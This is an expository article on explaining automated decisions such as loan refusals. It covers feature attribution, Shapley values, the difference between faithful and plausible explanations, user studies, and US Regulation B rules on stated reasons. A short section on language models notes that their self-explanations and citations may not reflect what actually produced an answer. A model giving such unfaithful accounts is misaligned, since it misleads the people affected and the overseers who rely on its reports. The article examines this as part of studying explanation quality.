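# Explaining AI decisions to the people they affect: reasons, citations and faithfulness

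## What an explanation of an automated decision is for

Lenders, public agencies and online platforms use computer systems to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, whose benefit stops and which posts stay up. An explanation of an automated decision is an account of why the system reached a particular result in a particular person's case. Researchers have worked on producing such accounts since the medical advice programs of the 1970s, and the field now goes by the name of explainable AI. Most of its problems already show up in a short refusal letter, here from an invented lender:

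> Thank you for applying for a loan of £8,000. Our automated assessment gave your application a score below our minimum, so we cannot offer you the loan. The main reasons were the balance on your credit cards and the length of time in your present job. If you think we have made a mistake, please contact us.

The woman who receives this letter is the decision subject, the person the decision concerns. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and owes her the explanation.

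Her score comes from a scoring model, a formula that turns facts about an applicant, called features, into a number. Lenders usually fit the formula to the records of past borrowers, and the number represents the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. A lender may use it to set the loan amount and interest rate, or to refuse the loan, as Tomsett, Braines and colleagues describe in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018). Suppose the invented lender's model has three features, and a higher score means a safer borrower. Every applicant starts at 500 points, gains 2 for each £1,000 of yearly income, loses 2 for each per cent of the credit card limit in use, and gains 10 for each year in the present job. According to the lender's file, this applicant earns £30,000 a year, uses 80 per cent of her card limit and has been in her job for one year. She scores 500 + 60 − 160 + 10 = 410, which is below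 the lender's minimum of 500.

Anyone can check that sum. But the most widely used models perform so many operations that nobody can work out a feature's role from the model's parameters, as Chen, Covert and colleagues point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). Someone has to construct the explanation separately, and the right way to do that depends on who will read it.

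### Who reads it

Developers read explanations to find faults. They want to know whether the model has learned a sensible pattern or an accident of the data, and they can understand a technical answer. For a long time they were also the main users of explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), based on interviews with organisations, found that most explanations of individual predictions went to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release, and that very few reached the people affected.

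The deployer's staff have more varied needs. The employee who answers the phone has to check that the right data went in and give a reason they can defend if the caller questions it. More senior staff set the cut-off and the rules around it, so they need to know when to distrust the score. Regulators and courts review past decisions, often months later and across many cases. Tomsett and colleagues point out that they need the deployer to have stored each decision with its explanation, or to be able to regenerate exactly the same explanation from the system as it was at the time. A lender that retrains its model every month can easily lose the ability to regenerate past explanations.

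The person affected by a decision knows only her own case, has no access to the model and usually has no training in statistics. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) note that the system's builder asks whether it works as intended, while she asks whether the decision is fair and what she could do differently next time. Her interests can also conflict with those of the decision-maker. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender worries that applicants who know too much will game it. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that choosing which features to mention gives the lender considerable power over what she can do next, which it uses paternalistically at best and in its own interest at worst.

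### What the decision subject can do with it

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that an explanation should help the person affected understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would bring a different result in future. Correcting wrong data is part of contesting a decision, but it requires such different information that it deserves separate treatment.

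A person affected by a decision may only want to understand it. Barocas and colleagues hold that, as a matter of procedural justice, she deserves to know which factors weighed most against her, whether or not she can change them.

She needs to know the values on file to correct wrong data. Suppose she has held her job for eleven years, but somebody typed 1. With the right figure, she would score 510 and get the loan. The letter cites "the length of time in your present job" but gives no number, so she may well conclude that this lender considers eleven years too short. More advice about the model would not help her. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that statements about what would have changed the outcome are an inefficient way to detect errors in data. The example supports their argument, because any such statement would be true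 of the mistyped record.

To contest a decision, a loan applicant needs grounds for demanding that the lender revoke it, or at least review or rerun it. Huang and Grote require evidence of a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review but not necessarily to overturn the decision. Evidence that an inadmissible feature made the difference meets this standard, for example evidence that a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had he been white. They stress that the relationship is adversarial at this point. The loan applicant suspects a mistake, and the lender may prefer that she not find it.

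Changing the next outcome is a more cooperative aim, because the applicant accepts the refusal as correct and looks for what to do about it. The usual tool is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have led to a different decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. The invented applicant would have passed with card use of 35 per cent, or with an income of £75,000. Only a change she can make gives her recourse, and changing one feature can change others. Barocas and colleagues note that a better-paid job also resets the length of employment. Under this model, if she moves to a job that pays £10,000 more a year, she gains 20 points but loses the 10 she had for her year of service. The lender may also have changed its model by the time she reapplies.

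A single counterfactual will rarely help a person both contest a decision and work out what to change to get a different one. Huang and Grote observe that the features that matter for contesting a decision, such as race, sex and age, tend to be ones the person cannot change.

### How a score becomes a list of reasons

The lender in the example found its "main reasons" by feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for a model's output. It compared the applicant with an average one, who earns £35,000, uses 40 per cent of the card limit, has five years in the job and scores 540. The applicant scored 130 points less. Card use accounts for 80 of those points, job length for 40 and income for 10, and the lender put the top two in the letter. *The Explanation Game* (2019) explains that additive attributions like these always sum to the difference between the model's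 output and some reference output.

The explanation depends heavily on the choice of reference. If we compare her instead with someone who only just passes, on £25,000 a year with 35 per cent card use and two years in the job, the gap is 90 points. Card use now counts 90 points against her and job length 10, while income, which counted against her in the previous comparison, counts 10 in her favour, even though neither the model nor the application has changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list "Compared to what?" among five choices that every method of this family makes, often without the user being told, and they conclude that no attribution is free of assumptions.

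Plain subtraction works here only because the model adds up its features separately. Suppose the lender also took off 60 points whenever an applicant combined card use above 70 per cent with less than two years in the job. Neither feature alone triggers the penalty, so how should they share it? The most popular answer comes from game theory, and Chen and colleagues introduce it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. To put invented figures on it, let Ann working alone earn the firm £100 a day, Ben alone £60, and the two together £220. Ann adds £100 if she arrives first and £160 if she arrives second, an average of £130. Ben's average is £90, and the two shares make up the £220. This average contribution, taken over every possible order of arrival, is the Shapley value. For a set $D$ of participants, where $v(S)$ is the profit that a group $S$ would make, participant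 $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what $i$ adds to the group $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

To explain a model, we treat its features as the employees and its output as the profit. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method based on this idea. In the lender's case, whichever of the two features is added second triggers the 60-point penalty, so each is assigned 30 points. A feature cannot be absent as an employee can, so the software must substitute another value, which again requires choosing a reference. The number of groups also doubles with every added feature, so software often estimates each feature's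 share.

An attribution describes how the model handled its inputs, not what will happen if the applicant changes something in her life. Sarpong and Commey count confusing the two as a major source of misreading when the stakes are high.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A second lender could send the applicant the same letter even if she lost most of her points because of her postcode. Its software picks reasons from a stock list because applicants tend to accept them. She would find this letter as convincing as the first.

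Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations its standard form. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, while a faithful one accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the attached reasons and believes they are what led the model to its prediction.

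Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if readers understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answer.

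Changing an input and rerunning the model can test whether an explanation is faithful. If the applicant's card use is set to the average of 40 per cent, the first lender's score should rise by the 80 points that the attribution assigned to card use, while the second lender's score would hardly move. The source of an explanation also matters, so *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) separates explanations derived from the deciding model from those derived from a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which is very useful to people who know where the approximation stops being accurate but misleading to others. Since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured by degree, so that a method can be judged on whether it is faithful enough for a given task or kind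 of case.

### Explanation and justification

A justification is an argument that a decision was right. It does not necessarily describe how anyone reached the decision, as Miller notes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly too large a quantity. The program could explain itself by translating its code into English. When asked about calcium, it reported that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 for a patient with a high level. This was faithful, but of little use to a doctor who wanted to know why calcium should matter. The medical reason is that high calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and together they can set off a dangerous rhythm. The programmers had used that knowledge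 to write the code, but the code did not contain it. Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the program from a store of medical facts and principles, record each step, and draw the justifications from that record. He also warned against the easier alternative of attaching ready-made sentences to each part of a program, because somebody can later change the code without updating the sentences.

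Swartout counted justification as one kind of explanation, and his system produced both from the same record. A lender's justification, however, may be unconnected to how it reached the decision. "People who use most of their card limit default more often" may be true and a good reason to refuse a loan, even if card use played no part in the refusal. A statement such as "a clerk typed 1 for 11" can explain a refusal without justifying it. Deployers have the least reason to volunteer this kind of explanation, but *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that people may need explanations most when the decision was unjustified.

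### Language models and retrieved documents

A scoring model returns only a number, so a person or another system must put the reasons into words, which a large language model can do directly. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by adding one short piece of text at a time, based on all the text before it. Further training gets it to answer questions and follow instructions. A deployer can have it draft the refusal letter from the scoring model's figures, or can give it the whole application and ask for a verdict with reasons. Reasons produced the second way are a self-explanation, the model's own account of why it gave its answer. The model generates that account the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the account matches the computation behind the verdict. Jacovi and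 Goldberg raised the same concern about earlier systems that learned to write explanations from human examples, because such training rewards plausibility.

On its own, a language model answers from patterns it learned in training, which may be out of date and which readers cannot look up. Retrieval-augmented generation first searches a collection of documents, such as a benefit agency's rules, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes its answer, usually with citations, so a claimant who asks why a payment stopped can get a reply with a link to the rule. But the search may fetch a rule that no longer applies, or the model may cite a passage that does not support its claim. The model may also produce a claim from its training and then attach a passage that supports it, even though the passage had no influence on the answer.

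### Four questions to ask

The same four questions apply to a lender's list of reasons and to a chatbot's answer with citations. Below, we ask them about the first lender's letter.

1. Is it true of this decision? Measured against the average applicant, card use and job length did cost her the most points, so the letter is true of the record on file. She has to take that on trust, since only someone who can run the model can confirm it.
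2. Can the reader understand it? The words are plain, but "the balance on your credit cards" leaves her guessing whether the lender minds the sum she owes or the share of her limit in use. Paying off part of the debt and closing a card would then do her no good under this model if the share stayed the same.
3. Can the reader act on it or contest it? She does not learn that 35 per cent card use would have been enough, and she has no recorded job length to compare with her own.
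4. Can the reader check its sources? The figure for her time in the job came from somewhere, perhaps her form, perhaps a credit agency. Had the lender printed the figure and its origin, she would have found the missing digit in a minute.

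## What affected people want to know

Researchers usually build an explanation method around what they can extract from a model. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) began with people's questions instead. They described a system to people with little or no knowledge of AI, gave them half an hour to ask anything about it, and answered each question aloud.

Twenty-four people took part, twelve for each of two systems. One was an algorithm for Austria's public employment service. It was designed to predict a job-seeker's chances of finding work from facts such as age, education and nationality, and a counsellor would use the score to help decide what support to offer. Privacy objections stopped the project in 2021, before it went live. The other was a wristband for older people in care that raises an alarm when the wearer falls and records sleep, movement and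 eating. Some participants were people these systems might assess, such as job-seekers and pensioners, and others were people who might work with the systems, such as job counsellors, care workers and a doctor.

Each participant had to vote at the end on whether to adopt the system, which gave them a reason to ask questions about it. For the first fifteen minutes, only their own curiosity guided their questions. For the next fifteen, they could also use the XAI Question Bank, a list of questions that other researchers had collected from AI developers and designers. Schmude and colleagues then sorted all the participants' questions into four categories and published the result as the XAI Novice Question Bank.

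| Category | Questions asked | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|
| System context | 69 | Why does the agency want this? Who is responsible for it? What happens once it is in use? |
| System usage | 89 | How do staff work with it? Can anyone correct it? How would it handle my case? |
| Data | 43 | Where do the data come from? Are they correct, representative and safe? |
| System specifications | 187 | What features does it consider, and why? What mistakes is it likely to make? |

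The count for specifications probably overstates how much people care about technical detail. Participants asked many of those questions only when they had the experts' list in front of them, and they read some of them aloud from it. The same goes for most of the questions about data. Participants asked about context and usage more readily without help.

A list of input factors, like the "main reasons" in the lender's letter, answers very little of this. Only 31 of the 388 questions were about features, and participants often wanted to know how much a feature counted or why it was included. One job counsellor asked what the feature "regional labor market" meant. The researcher replied that it showed how many jobs were available, but also stood in for the job-seeker's place of residence. The counsellor called that discriminatory. A letter that only named the feature would not have revealed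 that it stood in for residence.

People also asked questions that no method can answer by looking only at the model. A job-seeker asked whether there was a right of appeal, a counsellor asked what the options for correction were, and a care worker asked how quickly one could report a false alarm. The answers depend on the deployer's procedures, so someone at the deployer has to write them down. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), decision subjects similarly asked for help understanding a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible.

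People's questions also depended on how they saw the system. Those who thought it risky asked what the deployer was trying to achieve, while those who thought it harmless asked how it worked. Eleven of the twelve people who discussed the wristband voted for it. Five people voted for the employment algorithm, six voted against it and one declined to vote. Most of the questions about the deployer's intentions were about this algorithm.

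This evidence covers questions about systems more than questions about individual decisions. Only six questions were about how the system would treat a particular case, and someone who had received a refusal letter would presumably ask about their own case first.

### Adding information to a refusal

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, started from a refusal and tested the effect of lengthening the explanation an applicant gets. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 70 per cent of a set of 480 past home loan applications. The model used eleven features, including income, credit history and gender. From the remaining applications they picked some that the model had refused, and described those applicants to people recruited online. The 397 usable responses came from people with an average age under 26, nearly half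 of them students.

Each participant read about two refused applicants in one of four versions, assigned at random. Each version after the first kept all the information in the previous one and added more. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how adequate the information they received was (which the researchers call informational fairness) and how trustworthy the system seemed. They could also write what was missing.

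| What participants saw | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Wanted more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Plus the factors and the applicant's values | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Plus a ranking of the factors by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Plus three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

The ranking and the counterfactuals each raised informational fairness by a statistically significant amount. The list of factors did not, although it is the addition closest to what a refusal letter usually contains. The shortest version also didn't say that a computer had made the decision, so the first step in the table combines two changes. No single addition significantly raised trustworthiness, but the full package did compared with the bare refusal. The last column somewhat overstates satisfaction because the researchers counted anyone who left the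 question blank as satisfied.

The written comments help explain why the list of factors had so little effect. The list prompted new questions, such as why the lender considered these factors and not others, like the applicant's past loans or what the money was for. One participant complained that the list did not show which factors had counted for the applicant and which against. Among people who had seen the counterfactuals, 11 per cent still asked about the decision criteria, such as the thresholds an applicant had to meet.

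Schoeffer and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate two routes by which information might affect trust. More information made people feel better informed (a standardised effect of 0.37), and people who felt better informed trusted the system more (0.78). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.29. Apart from this route, information slightly lowered trust (a direct effect of −0.09), which leaves a total effect of 0.20. The researchers suspect that some participants saw things they disliked, especially gender. Learning that gender came last in the ranking reassured many of them.

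That ranking described the model as a whole, with credit history at the top and gender at the bottom for every applicant, so readers couldn't learn from it why this applicant had been turned down. Ratings of informational fairness still rose by more than a third of a point. One participant noticed that the length of the loan was near the bottom of the ranking, yet changing it would have got the applicant the loan. Both can be true, because a feature that rarely matters across all applicants can still decide a single case. But nobody had told the participants that one explanation was about the whole model and the other was about a single applicant.

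The experiment measured only perceptions. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that good explanations of an untrustworthy system should make people feel better informed and trust it less. The experiment did not vary the system's quality, so the results can't show whether readers would have spotted a bad one.

### Feeling informed and getting the answer right

A follow-up on the Austrian employment algorithm did check what people had learned. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, recruited 43 people, of whom 31 worked in eight groups and 12 worked alone. The researchers printed 36 cards, each with a question and a short answer, nine for each category of the question bank. Participants used them to answer four questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald:

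- Can he change the data stored about him, for instance to correct it?
- Does the system put his chances of employment in the high, medium or low band?
- Which kind of support will he get, if any?
- Can he appeal?

Two of these cover what a decision subject needs to know to correct or contest a decision. Based on each participant's score, people working alone got an average of 3.2 of the four right, and people in groups got 2.2. The eight members of the two job-seeker groups averaged 1.5, below the score of about 1.7 expected from random guessing.

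The samples were small, and all but one of the people who worked alone had been to university, so working alone may not be what helped them. Still, the people closest to being decision subjects got the least from the cards. One of them compared the language to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." People in the job-seeker groups also tended to give up when stuck, whereas a group of job trainers and colleagues who knew each other well got everything right.

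Another group, two job counsellors and a job trainer, discussed whether Harald could change his data and decided that he could, partly because he might get married, have children or move to another line of work. They had confused correcting a record with changing the life it describes. If people who advise job-seekers for a living can make this mistake, a refusal letter should probably make clear whether the reader is being invited to correct the record or to change their circumstances.

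People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how many questions they answered correctly. One job-seeker's rating rose from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale with two of the four answers right, while a retired participant's fell from 4 to 3 with all four right. Schmude and colleagues think that people rate their understanding against how much they believe there is to know, and that a table covered in cards makes them believe there is more. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who got no explanation rated their understanding higher than people who got a faithful one. In another experiment, lay readers preferred visual explanations but did better with text.

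So a deployer that surveys its customers about a new letter could easily pick the wrong one.

### Whether the explanation would support a challenge

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal may well consult a lawyer. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked nine experts on EU data protection law what they thought of the standard explanation methods, using a questionnaire and six follow-up interviews. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, and the researchers took the view that an explanation has to be good enough for people to use that right.

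The experts played the part of a bank's in-house legal adviser. They judged explanations that the bank might give to a customer whom its model had refused a loan:

- **Global SHAP**, a chart of the features that matter most across all applicants. The experts found it unclear and no use for contesting a decision or for checking that it was lawful and fair.
- **Local SHAP**, the same kind of chart for one applicant. Opinion split evenly on whether it would help to contest the decision. Most thought it inadequate for checking lawfulness.
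- **DiCE**, a table of altered applications that the model would have accepted. A small majority thought a customer could use it to contest the refusal, though not to check whether the refusal was lawful and fair.
- **LORE**, a pair of rules, one that led to the refusal and one that would have led to approval. The experts disagreed about almost everything here, but considered it insufficient as an account of the reasons.

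Only six people judged DiCE and four judged LORE, so the ranking means little, and the experts' complaints are more informative. One expert could not see how to build "a coherent argument" for a customer's creditworthiness from the global chart. Another observed that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", which is true, but they would have little to say in their challenge. In the interviews, some experts wanted a justification as well as an account of how the model worked, because a challenge has to argue that the decision was wrong in law or in fact.

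One expert liked DiCE because it let customers check that the bank had entered their data correctly. This may not be a benefit of DiCE itself, because the applicant's record appeared beside every explanation of an individual case, and the record alone is enough for that check.

In the questionnaire, the experts rated how far they agreed with statements such as that a customer could exercise the right to contest. They were not asked to draft an objection, so their answers are also perceptions, although better informed than most.

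### What people do after reading

There is much less evidence about what people do with an explanation. State and colleagues cite a 2021 survey that found only 21 per cent of counterfactual methods had been validated in experiments with people. Such experiments often measure only ratings or preferences.

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) asked participants which of several routes to a better decision they would choose. One refused to consider a credit score above 780, because it would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out raising their income by more than 20 per cent, because that would mean changing jobs. These answers are useful for designing recourse, but they record only what people say they would be willing to do. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) similarly summarises earlier user studies as showing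 that people generally *perceive* counterfactuals as more actionable than lists of important features, though a counterfactual that ignores their needs may be worse than the list.

The closest evidence on behaviour is *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), which observed participants who dealt with a model repeatedly and could work on improving their qualifications between decisions. However, the study varied the model's fairness but not its explanations.

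Two papers propose changing what the decision subject receives. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that she needs evidence that the decision is wrong, such as an incorrect value in her file, and that standard explanations are not designed to find it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a right to rerun the decision with altered inputs and use the results in an appeal. She would then choose which questions to ask, much as participants did in Schmude's interviews. Both arguments are conceptual, and *Beyond Explanation* argues from procedural fairness without claiming that outcomes would improve.

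### Imagined decisions

Hardly anyone in these studies was reading about a decision made about them. Schoeffer's participants judged a stranger's refusal, the legal experts advised an invented bank, and the Austrian algorithm was never used to score real job-seekers outside development. Some of Schmude's participants were looking for work themselves, which brings them closer to the people such a system would affect, but they were still voting on a proposal or answering questions about Harald.

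This could bias the results in either direction. People with a loan at stake might read far more carefully than students paid by the hour. In the follow-up study, a group of pensioners who felt the algorithm no longer concerned them approved it after looking at little besides the cards on data. But real stakes can also discourage people. One job-seeker in the first study doubted that the system represented their interests at all and thought it served the agency's.

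The problem is more basic for correcting data, because a stranger reading the file of the woman in the lender's example would see nothing wrong with it, however good the explanation, while she would know at once that she had been in her job for eleven years, not one. To test whether an explanation helps people correct mistakes, researchers would have to plant an error in people's own records, show them the records, and count how many find the error and get it fixed.

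## Reasons in US credit denial letters

In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons to the people they refuse since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. The theory was that a lender who has to explain a refusal is less likely to discriminate. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) write in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the notice is also meant to show applicants where they fell short, so they can do better next time, and to help them correct errors.

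The duty to explain fails if the stated reasons are untrue. For example, it would not deter discrimination if a lender could refuse someone because of her religion and cite her card debt instead. Shanklin and colleagues therefore read the rules as requiring faithful explanations.

### What the lender has to disclose

Regulation B implements the act, and its section 1002.9 covers refusals. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. Under section 1002.9(b)(2), the statement of reasons must be specific and include the principal reasons for the refusal. The section expressly treats it as insufficient to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The sentence in the opening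 letter about "a score below our minimum" would therefore not be enough by itself.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It also settles some practical points:

- No fixed number of reasons is necessary, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
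- When a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender may cite only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without "too short".
- It must name the real reason even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with credit. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
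- If an application passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed.
- A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, makes lenders disclose the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, if they used one. That list doesn't replace the reasons for the refusal, so an applicant may receive both.

Under these rules, the lender that picks reasons from a stock list while its model lowers people's scores for their postcode is breaking the law. The first lender comes close to complying. "The length of time in your present job" would comply, but "the balance on your credit cards" only loosely describes what the lender scores, which is the share of the card limit in use. The commentary requires the letter to give the factor but not the value on file, so an applicant could receive a fully compliant letter and still not know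 that somebody had typed 1 instead of 11.

The rules are much vaguer about what makes a reason "principal". Barocas and colleagues note that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines the term well. The commentary instead gives two ways to pick reasons.

### Two comparison groups, two letters

With both methods, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for all applicants, while the other uses only applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. A lender may use either, or any other method that produces substantially similar results.

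Suppose a lender scores applicants on three factors and approves anyone with at least 80 points. An applicant gets 15 points for credit use, 20 for length of credit history and 10 for recent applications, for a total of 45.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 15 | 40 | 25 | 34 | 19 |
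| Length of history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 33 | 13 |
| Recent applications | 10 | 24 | 14 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 94 | 49 | 82 | 37 |

Credit use is the first reason in both comparisons. If the letter has room for two reasons, the second is recent applications when the lender compares him with everyone, and length of history when it compares him with people who just passed. Those people also lost many points for recent applications, so his 10 points differ little from theirs. They passed partly because their histories were longer.

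He would respond differently to the two letters, because he can stop applying for credit tomorrow but can only wait for his credit history to lengthen. Both letters would be lawful, and the commentary doesn't require the lender to tell him which group it used. Fixing a factor named in a letter also may not help. If his credit use and length of history matched those of the people who barely passed, he would have 77 points and still fail. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) found a similar gap when language models explained refusals under benefit and access rules.

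Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing a refused applicant with applicants near the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused him, and it is supposed to help him understand where he fell short. A comparison with all applicants shows how he differs from them in general, but most of them may be far from the threshold.

### Shapley values make the same choice

A lender that uses a machine-learning model will probably compute the reasons for a denial with software such as SHAP. For a score that is a sum of points, the software reproduces the shortfalls in the table exactly.

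Write $s_i$ for the applicant's points on factor $i$ and $\bar b_i$ for the average points on that factor in the background data, the records that the software uses to fill in "absent" factors. If only the factors in a group $S$ take the applicant's values, the average score is

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} s_i + \sum_{i \notin S} \bar b_i$$

Adding factor $i$ to the group replaces $\bar b_i$ with $s_i$ and leaves every other term alone:

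$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = s_i - \bar b_i$$

The difference doesn't depend on which factors are already in the group, so the Shapley value, which is the average difference over all orders, is the same number. With all applicants as the background, switching credit use to the applicant's value lowers the score by 25 points, whether it is switched first (from 94 to 69) or last (from 70 to 45). The Shapley value is therefore −25, which is the shortfall with a minus sign. With people who just passed as the background, it is −19.

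Whoever picks the background data therefore also picks the comparison group, perhaps without knowing that the commentary covers this choice. Developers often draw the background from the model's training data, and a lender usually knows repayment outcomes only for people who got a loan. A sample of past borrowers may match neither of the commentary's two groups, because it leaves out everyone the lender refused and includes many people who passed comfortably. The lender would then have to check that its reasons are substantially similar to those from one of the commentary's methods.

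This derivation assumes that the software fills in missing factors from the background records, regardless of the applicant's other values. Some versions of the Shapley value instead draw the missing values from people who resemble the applicant on the known factors. These versions can attribute part of one factor's effect to another factor correlated with it, even when the score is a plain sum.

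### Interactions and correlated inputs

The commentary's two methods require each factor to have its own points, which a model that combines factors doesn't provide. A lender using such a model must rely on the commentary's permission to use other methods that produce "substantially similar" results, but it has no scorecard result to compare theirs with.

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed one such method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The lender first groups related features into factors that it can name to an applicant. It then computes each factor's Shapley value against a reference profile that the model would approve, and lists the factors with the largest values in the letter. The method measures effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of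 default to the chance of repayment.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example of how this can hide an important factor. Suppose a short credit history and high card use add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default when they occur together, but nothing separately. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect, assigning 2 each to short history and card use, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting card use alone would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the card figure was a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

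The alternative of ranking each factor by what correcting it alone would achieve can miss joint effects. If the model applies a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would assign it to neither. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule that handles both cases. They ask the lender to justify its choice of rule by the purposes of the notice. Error correction seems the most urgent of those purposes, and it is a reason not to hide a joint effect. But a letter with four reasons would often avoid the problem by including all the factors involved.

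Correlated inputs cause a different problem. A credit file contains the card limit, the balance and the share of the limit in use, and any two of these determine the third. Software that changes only one of them will test the model on a borrower who cannot exist. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) therefore treat the three as one block and always replace them together. The result applies only to the whole block, so the lender can't use it to choose among "high card use", "high balance" and "low limit". The lender also generally can't get the block's value by adding up separate values for the three fields.

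Even when refused applicants are compared only with people who just passed, the choice of those people can change the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit files, trained a model made of many small decision trees and refused the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants. They compared each refused applicant with people just on the passing side of the line, once with 50 drawn at random and once with the 50 whom the model's trees sorted most like the applicant. Switching groups changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of the refused applicants. Errors in the model had much less effect, since the fitted model and the true risk formula agreed on the leading reason 93 per cent of the time when the comparison group was held fixed.

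One applicant, chosen because the change was especially large, was using 53 per cent of a card limit of about $31,000 and had one account more than 90 days overdue. The randomly drawn people also used 53 per cent of their limits on average, but only about half had any late payments, so late payments accounted for 1.87 of a total gap of 1.76 log-odds units. Late payments could account for more than the total because other factors counted in the applicant's favour. The similar people had all paid late at some point but used only 27 per cent of their limits. Compared with them, card borrowing accounted for 1.14 units and late payments for 0.61.

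The comparison with the random group also produces an odd second reason, the age of the credit file. It was the only other factor that counted against this applicant, at 0.40, although the oldest account was more than 24 years old and the comparison group's averaged under seven years. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built their risk formula so that a young file lowers the risk of people who use a lot of their credit. A lender with this model would have to cite length of credit history, just as it would have to cite the age of a car. Because the commentary doesn't require the lender to say whether the history was too long or too short, a reason faithful to the model would almost certainly mislead the applicant into thinking that 24 years was too short.

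When inputs are correlated, a factor's contribution to a refusal can also differ from the evidence it adds that the applicant will default. Among the refused applicants in the simulation, card borrowing accounted for 0.42 units of the average score gap. But for a lender who already knew the rest of the file, learning about the borrowing added only 0.19 units of evidence that the person would default. The two figures use different comparisons and need not match. The difference is still a reason not to read an attribution as evidence of risk, since a lender can already infer much of what card use would show from late payments and inquiries. Regulation B requires the factors the model scored, so the letter should base its reasons on the attribution.

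### Testing the tools on credit models

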